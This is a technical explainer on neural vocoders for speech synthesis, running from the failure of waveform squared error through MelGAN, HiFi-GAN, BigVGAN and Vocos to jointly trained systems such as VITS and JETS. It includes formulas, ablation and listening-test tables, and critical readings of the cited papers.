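It would be simpler to compare each generated sample with the same sample in the recording, but this penalises differences that nobody can hear. Suppose a vocoder reproduces a steady 1,000 Hz tone perfectly, except that it starts slightly late. If both waves run between −1 and 1 and the delay is an angle φ, the average squared difference between them is

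1 − cos φ.

The average squared difference between silence and the tone is 0.5. A copy of the tone that is more than a sixth of a cycle late (φ = 60°) can score worse than silence, even though it sounds the same as the original. At 22,050 samples per second, a sixth of a cycle is less than four samples.

According to *SING* (2018), a paper on synthesising musical notes, squared error is a poor measure of how different two waveforms sound because it is very sensitive to small shifts. The phases of a voice's harmonics can also shift relative to each other. In *DDSP*, Engel, Hantrakul and colleagues (2020) give three example waveforms that differ in this way and sound identical, but would produce different losses in a model such as WaveNet.

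### The GAN principle

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. A generator G turns random numbers z into a sample, such as an image or a waveform. A discriminator D receives either a real sample or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. Both networks train on the same quantity,

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

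where E is an average and x is a real sample. The discriminator's training raises V and the generator's training lowers it, in alternating steps. The generator can learn from the discriminator because a program can calculate how a small change in each generated value would change the discriminator's output.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)),

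where p_real and p_gen are the probabilities of x among real and generated samples. If a waveform is three times as common among real recordings, the output is 0.75. If the generator matches the real distribution exactly, the output is 0.5 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the optimum for networks of unlimited capacity. In practice, training can fail. For example, the generator can collapse to a few outputs if it trains too long without an update to the discriminator.

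Adversarial training suits vocoders because several different waveforms can be correct for the same mel spectrogram. Squared error favours the average of these waveforms, but a discriminator can reject that average while accepting any of the correct ones. The discriminator is used only during training, so it does not slow synthesis.

Du, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Is GAN Necessary for Mel-Spectrogram-based Neural Vocoder?*, describe GAN vocoders as the most popular kind and argue that they learn about phase implicitly from their discriminators. When they removed the discriminators from three vocoders that do not predict phase explicitly, an automatic estimate of naturalness fell from about 3.9 to between 3.69 and 3.76. Their own vocoder predicts phase explicitly and trains without a discriminator. Listeners rated it 4.12, compared with 4.14 for a much larger GAN vocoder. Zhang, Zhang and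 colleagues (2026), in *PhaseGAN*, also predict amplitude and phase separately, but still use a GAN for the phase.

### WaveGAN and transposed convolution

*Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (Donahue, McAuley and Puckette, 2018) describes an early attempt to generate waveforms this way. Its model, WaveGAN, turned random numbers into about one second of sound, with no text or spectrogram as input. The researchers trained it on recordings of people saying the digits zero to nine. Listeners agreed with an automatic classifier about the digit in 58% of the generated clips, while they identified 95% of real digits correctly. They rated the sound quality of the generated clips 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for real recordings.

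One problem was audible tones from transposed convolution, the operation that WaveGAN uses to turn a short sequence into a longer one. Each input value multiplies a learned filter, and the program adds up the resulting copies of the filter, placing each a fixed distance (the stride) after the one before. With an input of 1, 1, 1, 1, a stride of 2 and the filter 1, 1, 1, the result is

1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1.

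The copies overlap at every other position, so a constant input produces an alternating output, which in audio is a tone. WaveGAN often produced one close to the musical note B. Because the tone always had the same phase, the discriminator could use it to detect generated clips without learning much about speech. Donahue and colleagues made this harder by shifting the discriminator's internal values in time by a small random number of steps.

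### MelGAN's generator

Kumar and colleagues instead made each filter twice as long as its stride. With the filter 1, 1, 1, 1 and a stride of 2, the example becomes 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, which is constant except at the ends.

This removes only the tones that come from uneven overlap. Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020), in *Upsampling Artifacts in Neural Audio Synthesis*, point out that the filter's values can also create a pattern. For example, the filter 1, 2, 1, 2 produces 2, 4, 2, 4 in the middle of the output. Training has to correct for this. When Pons and colleagues listened informally to trained models that separate the instruments in music, they still heard tones, especially in silent parts and with unfamiliar sounds.

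MelGAN's generator has four transposed convolutions, which lengthen the sequence 8, 8, 2 and 2 times. Together they produce 8 · 8 · 2 · 2 = 256 samples for each mel frame. As the sequence gets longer, the network stores fewer values at each position:

| Stage | Positions per second | Values at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 86 | 80 |
| After the first 8× step | 689 | 256 |
| After the second 8× step | 5,512 | 128 |
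| After the first 2× step | 11,025 | 64 |
| After the second 2× step | 22,050 | 32 |
| Waveform | 22,050 | 1 |

A stack of residual blocks follows each step. Each block adds its result to its input, so it only has to learn a correction. The blocks use dilated convolutions, as WaveNet does. Each convolution takes three inputs, spaced 1 position apart in the first layer, 3 in the second and 9 in the third. Together, the three layers cover 27 positions, with exactly one path from each position to the result. Kumar and colleagues chose this even coverage to avoid adding more repeated patterns.

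Unlike the original GAN, MelGAN has no random input. Adding noise made little audible difference, which surprised Kumar and colleagues because several waveforms can match the same mel spectrogram. But a vocoder only needs to produce one of them, and MelGAN always produces the same one for a given spectrogram.

The network also needs some form of normalisation, which makes training more stable by controlling the scale of its values or weights. Instance normalisation, common in image GANs, removed pitch information and made the speech sound metallic. Kumar and colleagues used weight normalisation, which writes each set of weights as

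w = g · v / ‖v‖,

so that training can adjust its size g separately from its direction v.

### Three discriminators and two losses

MelGAN trains against three discriminators with the same structure. One receives the waveform at its full sampling rate, another at half that rate and the third at a quarter. For audio at 22,050 samples per second, these versions can contain frequencies up to about 11,000, 5,500 and 2,800 Hz, which encourages the discriminators to learn different features.

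Each discriminator scores many overlapping windows instead of the whole clip. From the sizes of its layers, a window covers about 4,950 samples, or 225 milliseconds at the full rate. The scores can be any number, with high values for real speech, and the loss for discriminator k is

E[max(0, 1 − Dₖ(x))] + E[max(0, 1 + Dₖ(G(s)))],

where s is the mel spectrogram. This is called the hinge loss. A real window that scores 0.4 adds 0.6 to the loss, and one that scores above 1 adds nothing. A generated window adds nothing if it scores below −1. The paper prints "min" instead of "max", which must be a mistake: minimising that formula would ignore wrong scores and push correct ones towards infinity.

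The generator trains to raise the scores of its own output. It also has a feature-matching loss, which compares the discriminators' internal responses to the generated waveform with their responses to the real recording of the same sentence:

F = Σₖ Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) · ‖Dₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) − Dₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(G(s))‖₁.

Here Dₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of layer i in discriminator k, Nᵢ is the number of values in that layer, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The generator's full loss is

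−Σₖ E[Dₖ(G(s))] + 10 · E[F].

Feature matching compares the output with one particular recording through the discriminators' features, not sample by sample. The discriminators learn these features to tell real speech from generated speech, and an inaudible shift in the waveform is little help with that.

### What went wrong without each part

Kumar and colleagues trained versions of MelGAN, each with one change, for 400,000 steps and had listeners rate them. The ratings have confidence intervals between ±0.07 and ±0.11.

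| Version | MOS | Effect on the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.09 | – |
| No weight normalisation | 3.03 | High-frequency artefacts |
| One discriminator | 2.93 | Metallic, especially during breaths |
| No dilated convolutions | 2.60 | High-frequency artefacts |
| Added absolute-error (L1) loss on the waveform | 2.59 | Metallic, with high-frequency artefacts |
| Discriminator without windows | 2.29 | Very noisy |
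| Spectral normalisation | 1.33 | Very noisy |

Adding an L1 loss between waveforms made a working system worse, which supports the case against comparing waveforms directly. Spectral normalisation limits how strongly a network can respond to changes in its input, and Kumar and colleagues believe this interfered with feature matching.

The scores alone are weak evidence for using three discriminators, because the intervals for 3.09 and 2.93 overlap. The version with one discriminator failed more seriously on a set of recordings by six speakers, where it left out some words completely. The table has no version without feature matching, so it does not show how much that loss contributes.

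### GAN-TTS and Parallel WaveGAN

Two other GAN systems for speech appeared within weeks of MelGAN in autumn 2019. *High Fidelity Speech Synthesis with Adversarial Networks* (Bińkowski, Donahue and colleagues, 2019) describes GAN-TTS, which generates speech from linguistic features and pitch instead of a mel spectrogram. Its ten discriminators examine random windows of 10 to 150 milliseconds. Five of them also receive the linguistic features, so they can check whether the speech matches the text.

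GAN-TTS scored 4.21, while WaveNet had scored 4.41 in an earlier test with different training data. With a single discriminator for the whole two-second clip, GAN-TTS scored only 1.89. With ten discriminators that all used the shortest window, it scored 3.53, so varying the window length helped. Bińkowski and colleagues suggest that short windows work better because they are simpler to model and more numerous. A two-second clip contains 44,401 different 150-millisecond windows.

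Yamamoto, Song and Kim (2019), in *Parallel WaveGAN*, use a network similar to WaveNet to turn noise and a mel spectrogram into a waveform in one pass. They have only one discriminator and no feature matching. Instead, they compare spectrograms of the generated and real waveforms. If S and Ŝ are the magnitudes of the real and generated spectrograms, the loss is

‖S − Ŝ‖ / ‖S‖ + average of |log S − log Ŝ|.

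Because this loss uses only magnitudes, it does not penalise a tone shifted in time as squared error on the waveform does. Yamamoto and colleagues average it over windows of 10, 25 and 50 milliseconds, because short windows show timing more precisely and long ones show frequency more precisely. The mean opinion score was 4.06 with all three windows and 1.36 with only the 25-millisecond window, compared with 4.46 for real recordings. They suggest that a single setting lets the generator fit one kind of spectrogram without producing a good waveform.

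### MelGAN's listening test

For the main comparison, Kumar and colleagues trained MelGAN for about 2.5 million steps. They asked 200 English speakers wearing headphones to rate 15 clips each. The vocoders worked from mel spectrograms of real recordings.

| Speech | MOS |
|---|---|
| MelGAN | 3.61 ± 0.06 |
| WaveNet | 4.05 ± 0.05 |
| WaveGlow | 4.11 ± 0.05 |
| Real recordings | 4.52 ± 0.04 |

MelGAN scored 0.44 below WaveNet and 0.50 below WaveGlow, differences far larger than the confidence intervals, and its score was more than twice as far from that of the real recordings as WaveGlow's was. Kumar and colleagues are therefore too generous when they call it "comparable in quality" to both models. Elsewhere they acknowledge a "slight quality degradation" and expect further work on GANs to close the gap. *GAN Vocoder* (You, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes MelGAN as the first effective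 GAN vocoder but also says that it could not match the earlier models' scores.

The gap was slightly smaller in full text-to-speech. With an acoustic model called Text2mel, MelGAN scored 3.72 and WaveGlow 4.10. But WaveGlow scored 3.52 with a public version of Tacotron 2, so in this test changing the acoustic model affected the score more than changing the vocoder.

### Size and speed

MelGAN's advantage was efficiency. Kumar and colleagues measured all the models on the same computer, using either one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card or one CPU core. The vocoder ClariNet, like Parallel WaveNet, learns from a teacher network.

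| Model | Parameters | Samples per second, CPU | Samples per second, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 24.7 million | 63 | 79 |
| ClariNet | 10.0 million | 1,960 | 221,000 |
| WaveGlow | 87.9 million | 1,580 | 223,000 |
| MelGAN | 4.26 million | 51,900 | 2,500,000 |

On the GPU, MelGAN generated 2,500,000 samples per second, about 113 times faster than real time for audio at 22,050 samples per second. It was 11 times faster than WaveGlow in this test and almost five times faster than the speed reported in the WaveGlow paper. On the CPU, it was the only one of the four models to run faster than real time, at 2.4 times. At four bytes per parameter, MelGAN takes up about 17 megabytes, compared with 352 for WaveGlow.

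Parallel WaveGAN is even smaller, with 1.44 million parameters, but MelGAN was about three times as fast when You et al. timed versions of both generators. This is probably because Parallel WaveGAN runs all its main layers at the full sampling rate, while MelGAN does much of its work on shorter sequences.

MelGAN was thus much faster and smaller, but gave up some quality. Its small generator probably didn't cause the lower quality, since You and colleagues found that it performed as well as the generator of its successor, HiFi-GAN, when they trained both with HiFi-GAN's discriminators.

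## HiFi-GAN: a discriminator for periodic patterns

HiFi-GAN keeps MelGAN's general design but adds a new kind of discriminator. Voiced speech consists of sine waves with many different periods, and Kong, Kim and Bae (2020) argue in *HiFi-GAN* that a vocoder has to model these repeating patterns to sound realistic. Their experiments suggest that MelGAN's discriminators are bad at detecting errors in these patterns.

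### What averaging hides

Two of MelGAN's three discriminators receive a shortened waveform in which each value is an average of neighbouring samples. Averaging the signal 1, −1, 1, −1 in pairs gives 0, 0, which is silence. Taking every second sample instead gives 1, 1 and leaves −1, −1. Both sequences are constant, but a discriminator can still tell them apart from silence.

At 22,050 samples per second, this signal oscillates at 11,025 Hz, the highest frequency a waveform can hold. Averaging in pairs weakens lower frequencies less. It multiplies the amplitude of a component at f hertz by cos(πf / 22,050), so a component at 8,000 Hz keeps 42% of its amplitude and one at 1,000 Hz keeps 99%. MelGAN's first discriminator still receives the full waveform, so at least one of the three discriminators receives every frequency.

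### Reading the waveform in columns

The multi-period discriminator skips samples instead of averaging them. For a period of 3, the program writes the waveform into a grid three columns wide. Twelve samples fill four rows:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 |

The network's filters are one column wide, so it processes samples 1, 4, 7 and 10 together, separately from 2, 5, 8 and 11. The generator still gets feedback on every sample because the grid contains all of them.

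HiFi-GAN has five of these networks, with periods of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 samples. The periods are much shorter than a cycle of the voice, which lasts about 220 samples at 100 Hz. With a period of 11, each column is the recording reduced to about 2,005 samples per second. Because there is no smoothing, frequencies too high for that rate show up as lower ones, just as the alternation above turned into a constant. Kong and colleagues chose prime numbers to reduce overlap. With periods of 2 and 4, every column of the second grid would be part of a column of the first.

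A column never contains neighbouring samples, so HiFi-GAN also has a multi-scale discriminator. It consists of three networks modelled on MelGAN's, which bring the total number of discriminators to eight.

### The generator and its losses

Like MelGAN's generator, HiFi-GAN's uses transposed convolutions to lengthen the mel spectrogram by a factor of 256 and takes no random input. HiFi-GAN's generator adds a new component called multi-receptive-field fusion. After each lengthening step, several residual blocks process the same values in parallel, and the network sums their outputs. In the largest version, the three blocks have filters of length 3, 7 and 11. Given the lengths and spacing of these filters, the blocks cover 25, 73 and 121 positions, so the generator can combine short patterns with longer ones.

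Each discriminator learns to output 1 for real speech and 0 for generated speech by minimising

(Dₖ(x) − 1)² + Dₖ(G(s))²,

where x is the recording and s its mel spectrogram. The generator minimises

Σₖ [ (Dₖ(G(s)) − 1)² + 2 · Fₖ ] + 45 · M.

If a discriminator scores a generated clip 0.8, the clip adds 0.64 to the discriminator's loss but only 0.04 to the first term of the generator's. Fₖ is the feature-matching loss also used in MelGAN. M is the absolute difference between the mel spectrograms of the generated and real waveforms. It ignores phase, as Parallel WaveGAN's spectrogram loss does, and stabilises training from the early stages. The terms have different scales, so the weights 2 and 45 do not measure their relative importance.

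### HiFi-GAN's listening test

Kong and colleagues tested three generators with the same discriminators. V1 is the largest, V2 stores a quarter as many values at each position, and V3 has fewer layers. The vocoders generated speech from the spectrograms of 50 LJSpeech recordings held out from training. The speeds were measured on a V100 graphics card and a laptop CPU.

| Speech | MOS | Parameters | Times real time, CPU | Times real time, GPU |
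|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 4.45 ± 0.06 | – | – | – |
| HiFi-GAN V1 | 4.36 ± 0.07 | 13.92 million | 1.4 | 168 |
| HiFi-GAN V2 | 4.23 ± 0.07 | 0.92 million | 9.7 | 765 |
| HiFi-GAN V3 | 4.05 ± 0.08 | 1.46 million | 13.4 | 1,187 |
| WaveNet | 4.02 ± 0.08 | 24.73 million | – | 0.003 |
| WaveGlow | 3.81 ± 0.08 | 87.73 million | 0.2 | 23 |
| MelGAN | 3.79 ± 0.09 | 4.26 million | 6.6 | 646 |

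V1 scored only 0.09 below the recordings, but one listening test is not enough to establish whether the speech sounds human. It was also slower than MelGAN. V2 was a clearer improvement, as it was less than a quarter of MelGAN's size, slightly faster, and scored 0.44 higher. V3 scored about the same as an open-source WaveNet and ran several hundred thousand times faster.

MelGAN scored 0.02 below WaveGlow in this test, a much smaller gap than in Kumar and colleagues' test. HiFi-GAN also did well on speakers absent from its training data, and in full text-to-speech after further training on predicted spectrograms.

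### How much the multi-period discriminator contributes

To find out which parts mattered, Kong and colleagues trained versions of V3, each with one change, for 500,000 steps. They also added the multi-period discriminator to MelGAN.

| Version | MOS |
|---|---|
| Real recordings | 4.57 |
| HiFi-GAN V3 | 4.10 |
| One residual block in place of several | 3.92 |
| Periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 | 3.90 |
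| No multi-scale discriminator | 3.74 |
| No mel-spectrogram loss | 3.25 |
| No multi-period discriminator | 2.28 |
| MelGAN | 2.88 |
| MelGAN with the multi-period discriminator | 3.35 |

Removing the multi-period discriminator lowered HiFi-GAN's score by 1.82, about five times as much as removing the multi-scale one. This drop probably overstates the discriminator's value. Without it, HiFi-GAN scored worse than MelGAN despite having similar discriminators and an extra loss, so the remaining parts may have worked poorly together. Adding the discriminator to MelGAN raised the score by 0.47, which is a more cautious estimate. The mel-spectrogram loss seems to account for much of the remaining difference between the two models, since MelGAN with the new discriminator scored about the same as HiFi-GAN without that loss.

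In a separate experiment, Kong and colleagues tested the discriminators on pure tones. They generated 40,000 sine waves between 1 and 8,000 Hz, with random phases and strengths. They labelled a small share of the frequencies "false" and the rest "true", and trained each kind of discriminator to tell the two labels apart. The test used 8,000 new waves, half of them false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

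| Share of false frequencies in training | Multi-scale | Multi-period |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 59% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 85% |

With the fewest false examples, the multi-scale discriminator did no better than guessing. Tones with arbitrary labels are much simpler than speech, but the result supports the explanation that averaging hides periodic patterns. Another small experiment also supports it. Kong and colleagues trained 1,000 adjustable values to copy a fixed wave. The copy was close when the discriminators received skipped samples, but noisy when they received averages, because averaging made the noisy copy look much like the original.

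### UnivNet: blurred high frequencies

The usual mel spectrogram for HiFi-GAN and MelGAN stops at 8,000 Hz, so the vocoder has to generate the higher frequencies without that information. In *UnivNet*, Jang, Lim and colleagues (2021) extended the spectrogram to 12,000 Hz, the limit for audio at 24,000 samples per second. They found that some vocoders, such as Parallel WaveGAN, still produced blurred spectrograms.

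UnivNet keeps HiFi-GAN's multi-period discriminator and adds a multi-resolution discriminator, which receives magnitude spectrograms computed with the same three window lengths as Parallel WaveGAN's loss. UnivNet thus trains networks to find differences that Parallel WaveGAN measured only with a fixed formula.

A small version of UnivNet scored 3.92. Without the multi-resolution discriminator it scored 3.38 and sounded metallic, and without the multi-period discriminator it scored 3.15. Adding MelGAN's multi-scale discriminator to the other two barely changed the score (3.90), so it seems unnecessary when both are present.

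The full UnivNet scored 3.93 on speakers from the training data, barely above HiFi-GAN's 3.89. It was about 1.5 times as fast, at 204 times real time.

### BigVGAN: unfamiliar sounds

You et al. found that the choice of generator mattered little when a vocoder reproduced a single speaker's voice. Lee, Ping et al. (2022), in *BigVGAN*, argue that it does matter for a universal vocoder, which should also handle noisy rooms, singing and music that it was not trained on. They changed HiFi-GAN's generator and replaced its multi-scale discriminator with UnivNet's multi-resolution one.

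The first change concerns the activation function, a simple curve that a network applies to its values between layers. HiFi-GAN's leaves positive values alone and shrinks negative ones, so it has no repeating shape. BigVGAN uses the Snake function,

f(x) = x + (1/α) · sin²(αx),

which adds a ripple that repeats every π/α. Training adjusts α separately for each channel of the network. The slope, 1 + sin(2αx), is never negative, so a larger input never gives a smaller output, which makes training easier.

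Snake can also create frequencies that are too high for the sampling rate. For example, it adds a 14,000 Hz component to a 7,000 Hz tone. At 24,000 samples per second, that component would appear as a false tone at 10,000 Hz, an error called aliasing. BigVGAN therefore doubles the sampling rate before applying Snake, filters out the frequencies that are too high, and then halves the rate.

Lee and colleagues also enlarged the generator from 14 million to 112 million parameters. At first, training collapsed within a few thousand steps. They prevented this by halving the learning rate, doubling the number of clips per step and limiting the size of each update.

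On ordinary speech, the large BigVGAN scored 4.11 and HiFi-GAN 4.08, which is no real difference. The improvement showed when listeners heard each result next to the original and rated the similarity from 1 to 5. On music and singing, the average ratings were:

| Version | Similarity |
|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN | 4.08 |
| BigVGAN, 14 million parameters, no Snake or filter | 4.12 |
| The same with Snake but no filter | 4.15 |
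| The same with Snake and filter | 4.20 |
| BigVGAN, 112 million parameters | 4.26 |
| Real recordings | 4.57 |

Size alone does not explain the gain. When Lee and colleagues enlarged HiFi-GAN to the same 112 million parameters, listeners still chose BigVGAN in 58% of comparisons on full musical mixes. The evidence that more varied training data helps is weaker. Similarity was 4.38 after training on all of LibriTTS, a large collection of audiobook readings, and 4.31 after training on only a cleaner part of it, but the confidence intervals overlap. The large BigVGAN model ran at 45 times real time, about half HiFi-GAN's speed on the same graphics card.

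Lee and colleagues also dispute UnivNet's lead. In their tests, HiFi-GAN matched or beat it on unfamiliar recordings, but they used an unofficial copy of UnivNet trained on less data.

### Vocos: the cost of lengthening

In HiFi-GAN and BigVGAN, much of the running time goes to processing long sequences near the end of the network. *Vocos* (Siuzdak, 2023) avoids this by keeping one position per spectrogram frame throughout the network. For each frame, the network predicts the strength and phase of 513 frequencies. An inverse Fourier transform, a fixed calculation with very fast algorithms, then turns these into sound.

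Phase is awkward to predict because angles wrap around. Angles of 3.1 and −3.1 radians look far apart as numbers, but they differ by only 0.08 radians on the circle. Vocos predicts an unrestricted number p for the phase and m for the strength, and computes the Fourier coefficient as

e^m · (cos p + i · sin p).

Any value of p gives a valid angle, and there is no jump at the edge of the range. When Siuzdak instead made the network predict an angle between −π and π, an automatic estimate of naturalness fell from 3.73 to 3.59. iSTFTNet, an earlier modification of HiFi-GAN, replaced only the last two lengthening steps with the inverse transform, because replacing more badly damaged the sound.

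Vocos is trained with the multi-period and multi-resolution discriminators. Siuzdak compared it with HiFi-GAN and the small BigVGAN on spectrograms of real recordings. *Toward Complex-Valued Neural Networks for Waveform Generation* (2026) reports a later test of the same three designs on spectrograms from Matcha-TTS. The speeds are from Siuzdak.

| Vocoder | MOS, real spectrograms | MOS, Matcha-TTS | Times real time, CPU | Times real time, GPU |
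|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN | 3.54 | 3.85 | 5.8 | 496 |
| BigVGAN, 14 million parameters | 3.64 | 3.92 | 0.4 | 99 |
| Vocos | 3.62 | 3.91 | 170 | 6,697 |
| Real recordings | 3.81 | – | – | – |

Siuzdak found no significant difference in quality between Vocos and BigVGAN. Vocos was about 13 times as fast as HiFi-GAN on the GPU and 29 times as fast on the CPU. In the later test, on different hardware, it was 18 times as fast on the GPU.

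### Diffusion and flow-matching vocoders

The methods that replaced squared error in acoustic models can also produce waveforms. *MelShield* (2026) gives DiffWave as an example of a diffusion vocoder. A diffusion vocoder runs its network again for each denoising step, while a GAN vocoder runs its network only once.

Recent work has therefore focused on reducing the number of steps. *WaveFM* (Luo, Miao and Duan, 2025) reports that ordinary flow matching can give poor audio when applied directly to vocoders. It instead starts from noise that already follows the energy in the mel spectrogram, and so is closer to the target audio, and adds a loss that compares spectrograms. Further training then enables the model to generate the audio in one step.

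One step of ordinary flow matching gives a blurred average, such as 150 Hz in the earlier example with pitches of 100 and 200 Hz. *One-Step Token-to-Waveform Generation with MeanFlow in Latent Space* (2026) uses a network that predicts the average velocity over a whole interval. For a sample that starts at 175 Hz, that velocity would be +25, so one step would reach 200 Hz. The method works on compressed audio, which a decoder then turns into a waveform.

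*Flow2GAN* (2025) combines the two approaches by adding GAN training to a flow-matching vocoder. With one step, it beat Vocos and WaveFM on most measures, but not on PESQ, a standard automatic score for speech quality. Diffusion and flow-matching vocoders can thus generate audio in one step, as GAN vocoders do, but they need extra training to do so, which in this case was GAN training.

### Vocoders in the systems of 2026

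Leading systems still use GAN vocoders. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a language model plans the speech, flow matching produces a mel spectrogram and a version of BigVGAN produces the waveform. On 16 July 2026, the system ranked first on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which is based on blind comparisons between pairs of voices, although its confidence interval overlapped with that of Simba 3.2.

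HiFi-GAN and Vocos are also still in use. *RAF* (2026) proposes a new adversarial loss and tests it on HiFi-GAN, BigVGAN and Vocos. It describes HiFi-GAN as one of the most widely adopted vocoders. F5-TTS works with either BigVGAN or Vocos, according to *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026).

BigVGAN can add delay in live conversation. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a system. One uses flow matching and a modified BigVGAN, which has to wait for an extra 130 milliseconds of upcoming speech before it can produce sound. The other replaces both with a small network that decodes audio codes directly and needs no future input. This reduced the decoding time for each 320-millisecond piece of speech from 25 to 4 milliseconds.

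That small network also trained against a discriminator, and other systems without mel spectrograms have kept more of HiFi-GAN's method. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a decoder based on BigVGAN that produces 48,000 samples per second and trains with multi-period discriminators and feature matching. The decoder in the *Luna-TTS Family Technical Report* (2026) trains with multi-period and multi-resolution discriminators. These reports cover only published designs, so they cannot show how common GAN vocoders are in closed commercial products.

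In systems that still use a mel spectrogram, the vocoder can be a small part of the whole. In *VoxMel TTS Technical Report*, Guan, Ye and colleagues (2026) pair a 690-million-parameter acoustic model with a ready-made Vocos vocoder of 13.6 million parameters. They note that developers can upgrade the vocoder without retraining the rest of the system.

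## Joining the two networks, and designs that replaced the mel spectrogram

A program can compute a mel spectrogram from any recording, so developers can train the acoustic model and the vocoder separately. They can train the vocoder on recordings without transcripts, test each network alone, and replace one while keeping the other.

The acoustic model or the vocoder can be replaced separately only if both use the same kind of mel spectrogram. When Kong and colleagues tested vocoders with Tacotron 2, they left out MelGAN and WaveNet because the public versions used spectrograms prepared differently and produced poor audio from Tacotron 2's output.

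### Real spectrograms in training, predicted ones in use

Separate training has another cost, even when the settings match. The vocoder learns from real spectrograms but in use receives smoother, predicted ones, which is why a WaveNet trained on real spectrograms did worse with Tacotron 2. Shen and colleagues also tested both versions of WaveNet on real spectrograms:

| | Tested on predicted spectrograms | Tested on real spectrograms |
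|---|---|---|
| WaveNet trained on predicted spectrograms | 4.53 | 4.45 |
| WaveNet trained on real spectrograms | 4.36 | 4.52 |

Each WaveNet did best on the kind of spectrogram it was trained on. With matched training, speech from predicted spectrograms scored as high as speech from real ones, so the smoothing did little harm to a vocoder trained on smoothed input.

Kong and colleagues found a larger effect with HiFi-GAN. They first used Tacotron 2 with vocoders trained on real spectrograms, then fine-tuned the vocoders (continued their training) on Tacotron 2's predictions for up to 100,000 steps. Real recordings scored 4.23 in this test.

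| Vocoder | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN V1 | 3.91 | 4.18 |
| HiFi-GAN V2 | 3.88 | 4.12 |
| HiFi-GAN V3 | 3.89 | 4.02 |
| WaveGlow | 3.69 | 3.66 |

WaveGlow did not improve with fine-tuning, and Kong and colleagues do not explain why. HiFi-GAN V1 had beaten V3 by 0.31 on real spectrograms, but before fine-tuning all three versions scored almost the same on predicted ones, because the mismatch between the two kinds of spectrogram hid V1's advantage.

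Kong and colleagues also converted the generated speech back into mel spectrograms. Before fine-tuning, these closely matched Tacotron 2's predictions, so HiFi-GAN was accurately reproducing spectrograms that were already noisy. After fine-tuning, the match was worse but the speech sounded better, apparently because HiFi-GAN had learned to correct its input.

Fine-tuning makes the two networks less independent, because the vocoder can't finish training until the acoustic model is ready. Its predictions must also line up in time with the recording, so Tacotron 2 has to generate them with teacher forcing.

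### VITS: one training run for both parts

Joint training avoids the extra stage. *Conditional Variational Autoencoder with Adversarial Learning for End-to-End Text-to-Speech* (Kim, Kong and Son, 2021) introduced VITS, which replaces the mel spectrogram between the two parts with latents, a numerical representation that the network learns during training.

VITS is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder takes a spectrogram of a recording with all 513 frequencies of the Fourier transform instead of 80 mel bands. For each frame, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every latent value. VITS samples the latent values from these distributions, and the decoder, which is essentially the HiFi-GAN V1 generator, turns them into a waveform.

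For synthesis, the latents have to come from text. A text encoder predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each phoneme, and the alignment search from Glow-TTS matches phonemes to frames. One term of the loss pulls the two sets of distributions together. For a single latent value, and leaving out the normalising flow described below, it is on average

ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2s²) − ½,

where μ and σ come from the recording, and m and s from the text. Suppose the recording gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the text encoder predicts 0 and 1. The loss is 0.82. Correcting the mean reduces it to 0.32, and correcting the standard deviation as well reduces it to zero.

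One normal distribution per phoneme is too simple to describe real speech, so VITS uses a normalising flow, as Glow-TTS does. The flow converts the recording's latents into a form that the text encoder can predict more easily. Removing it lowered the mean opinion score from 4.50 to 2.98. The score fell only to 4.31 when the encoder that processes the recording received a mel spectrogram instead of the full spectrogram.

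The remaining losses include HiFi-GAN's adversarial, feature-matching and mel-spectrogram losses, but VITS uses only the multi-period discriminator from HiFi-GAN. To save memory, the decoder trains on pieces of 32 frames, about 0.37 seconds each. VITS needs the recording encoder and the discriminator only during training.

Joint training does not automatically remove the mismatch, because the decoder still learns from latents that come from recordings, not from latents predicted from text. But the loss reduces the gap between the two kinds of latents throughout training, and during synthesis the model samples from the predicted distribution instead of using an average.

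Kim and colleagues compared VITS with two-network systems on LJSpeech:

| System | MOS |
|---|---|
| Tacotron 2 and HiFi-GAN | 3.77 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 4.25 |
| Glow-TTS and HiFi-GAN | 4.14 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 4.32 |
| VITS | 4.43 |
| Real recordings | 4.46 |

The confidence intervals of VITS and the fine-tuned Glow-TTS system just overlap. Fine-tuning the vocoder alone closed more than half of the gap between Glow-TTS and the recordings. Glow-TTS sounded better with a vocoder fine-tuned on Tacotron 2's predictions than with one fine-tuned on Glow-TTS's own, so fine-tuning a vocoder on one acoustic model's predictions can also help with another's.

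VITS had a clearer lead on a dataset with 109 speakers. It scored 4.38, the same as the recordings, while the best two-network system scored 3.82. It was also faster, running at 67 times real time, compared with 27 for Glow-TTS with HiFi-GAN on the same GPU.

### JETS: FastSpeech 2 and HiFi-GAN without a spectrogram between them

*JETS* (Lim, Jung and Kim, 2022) uses a simpler design that connects FastSpeech 2 directly to HiFi-GAN and drops the loss that makes FastSpeech 2 predict a mel spectrogram. FastSpeech 2 still produces one vector per frame, but the vector can hold any information that helps HiFi-GAN. Mel spectrograms are used only in training, where one of HiFi-GAN's losses compares the mel spectrogram of the generated waveform with that of the recording.

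Unlike the decoder in VITS, HiFi-GAN in JETS trains on vectors computed from the text. A smaller mismatch remains, because training uses durations measured from the recording and synthesis uses predicted ones. JETS learns to measure those durations during the same training run, so it needs no separate alignment program.

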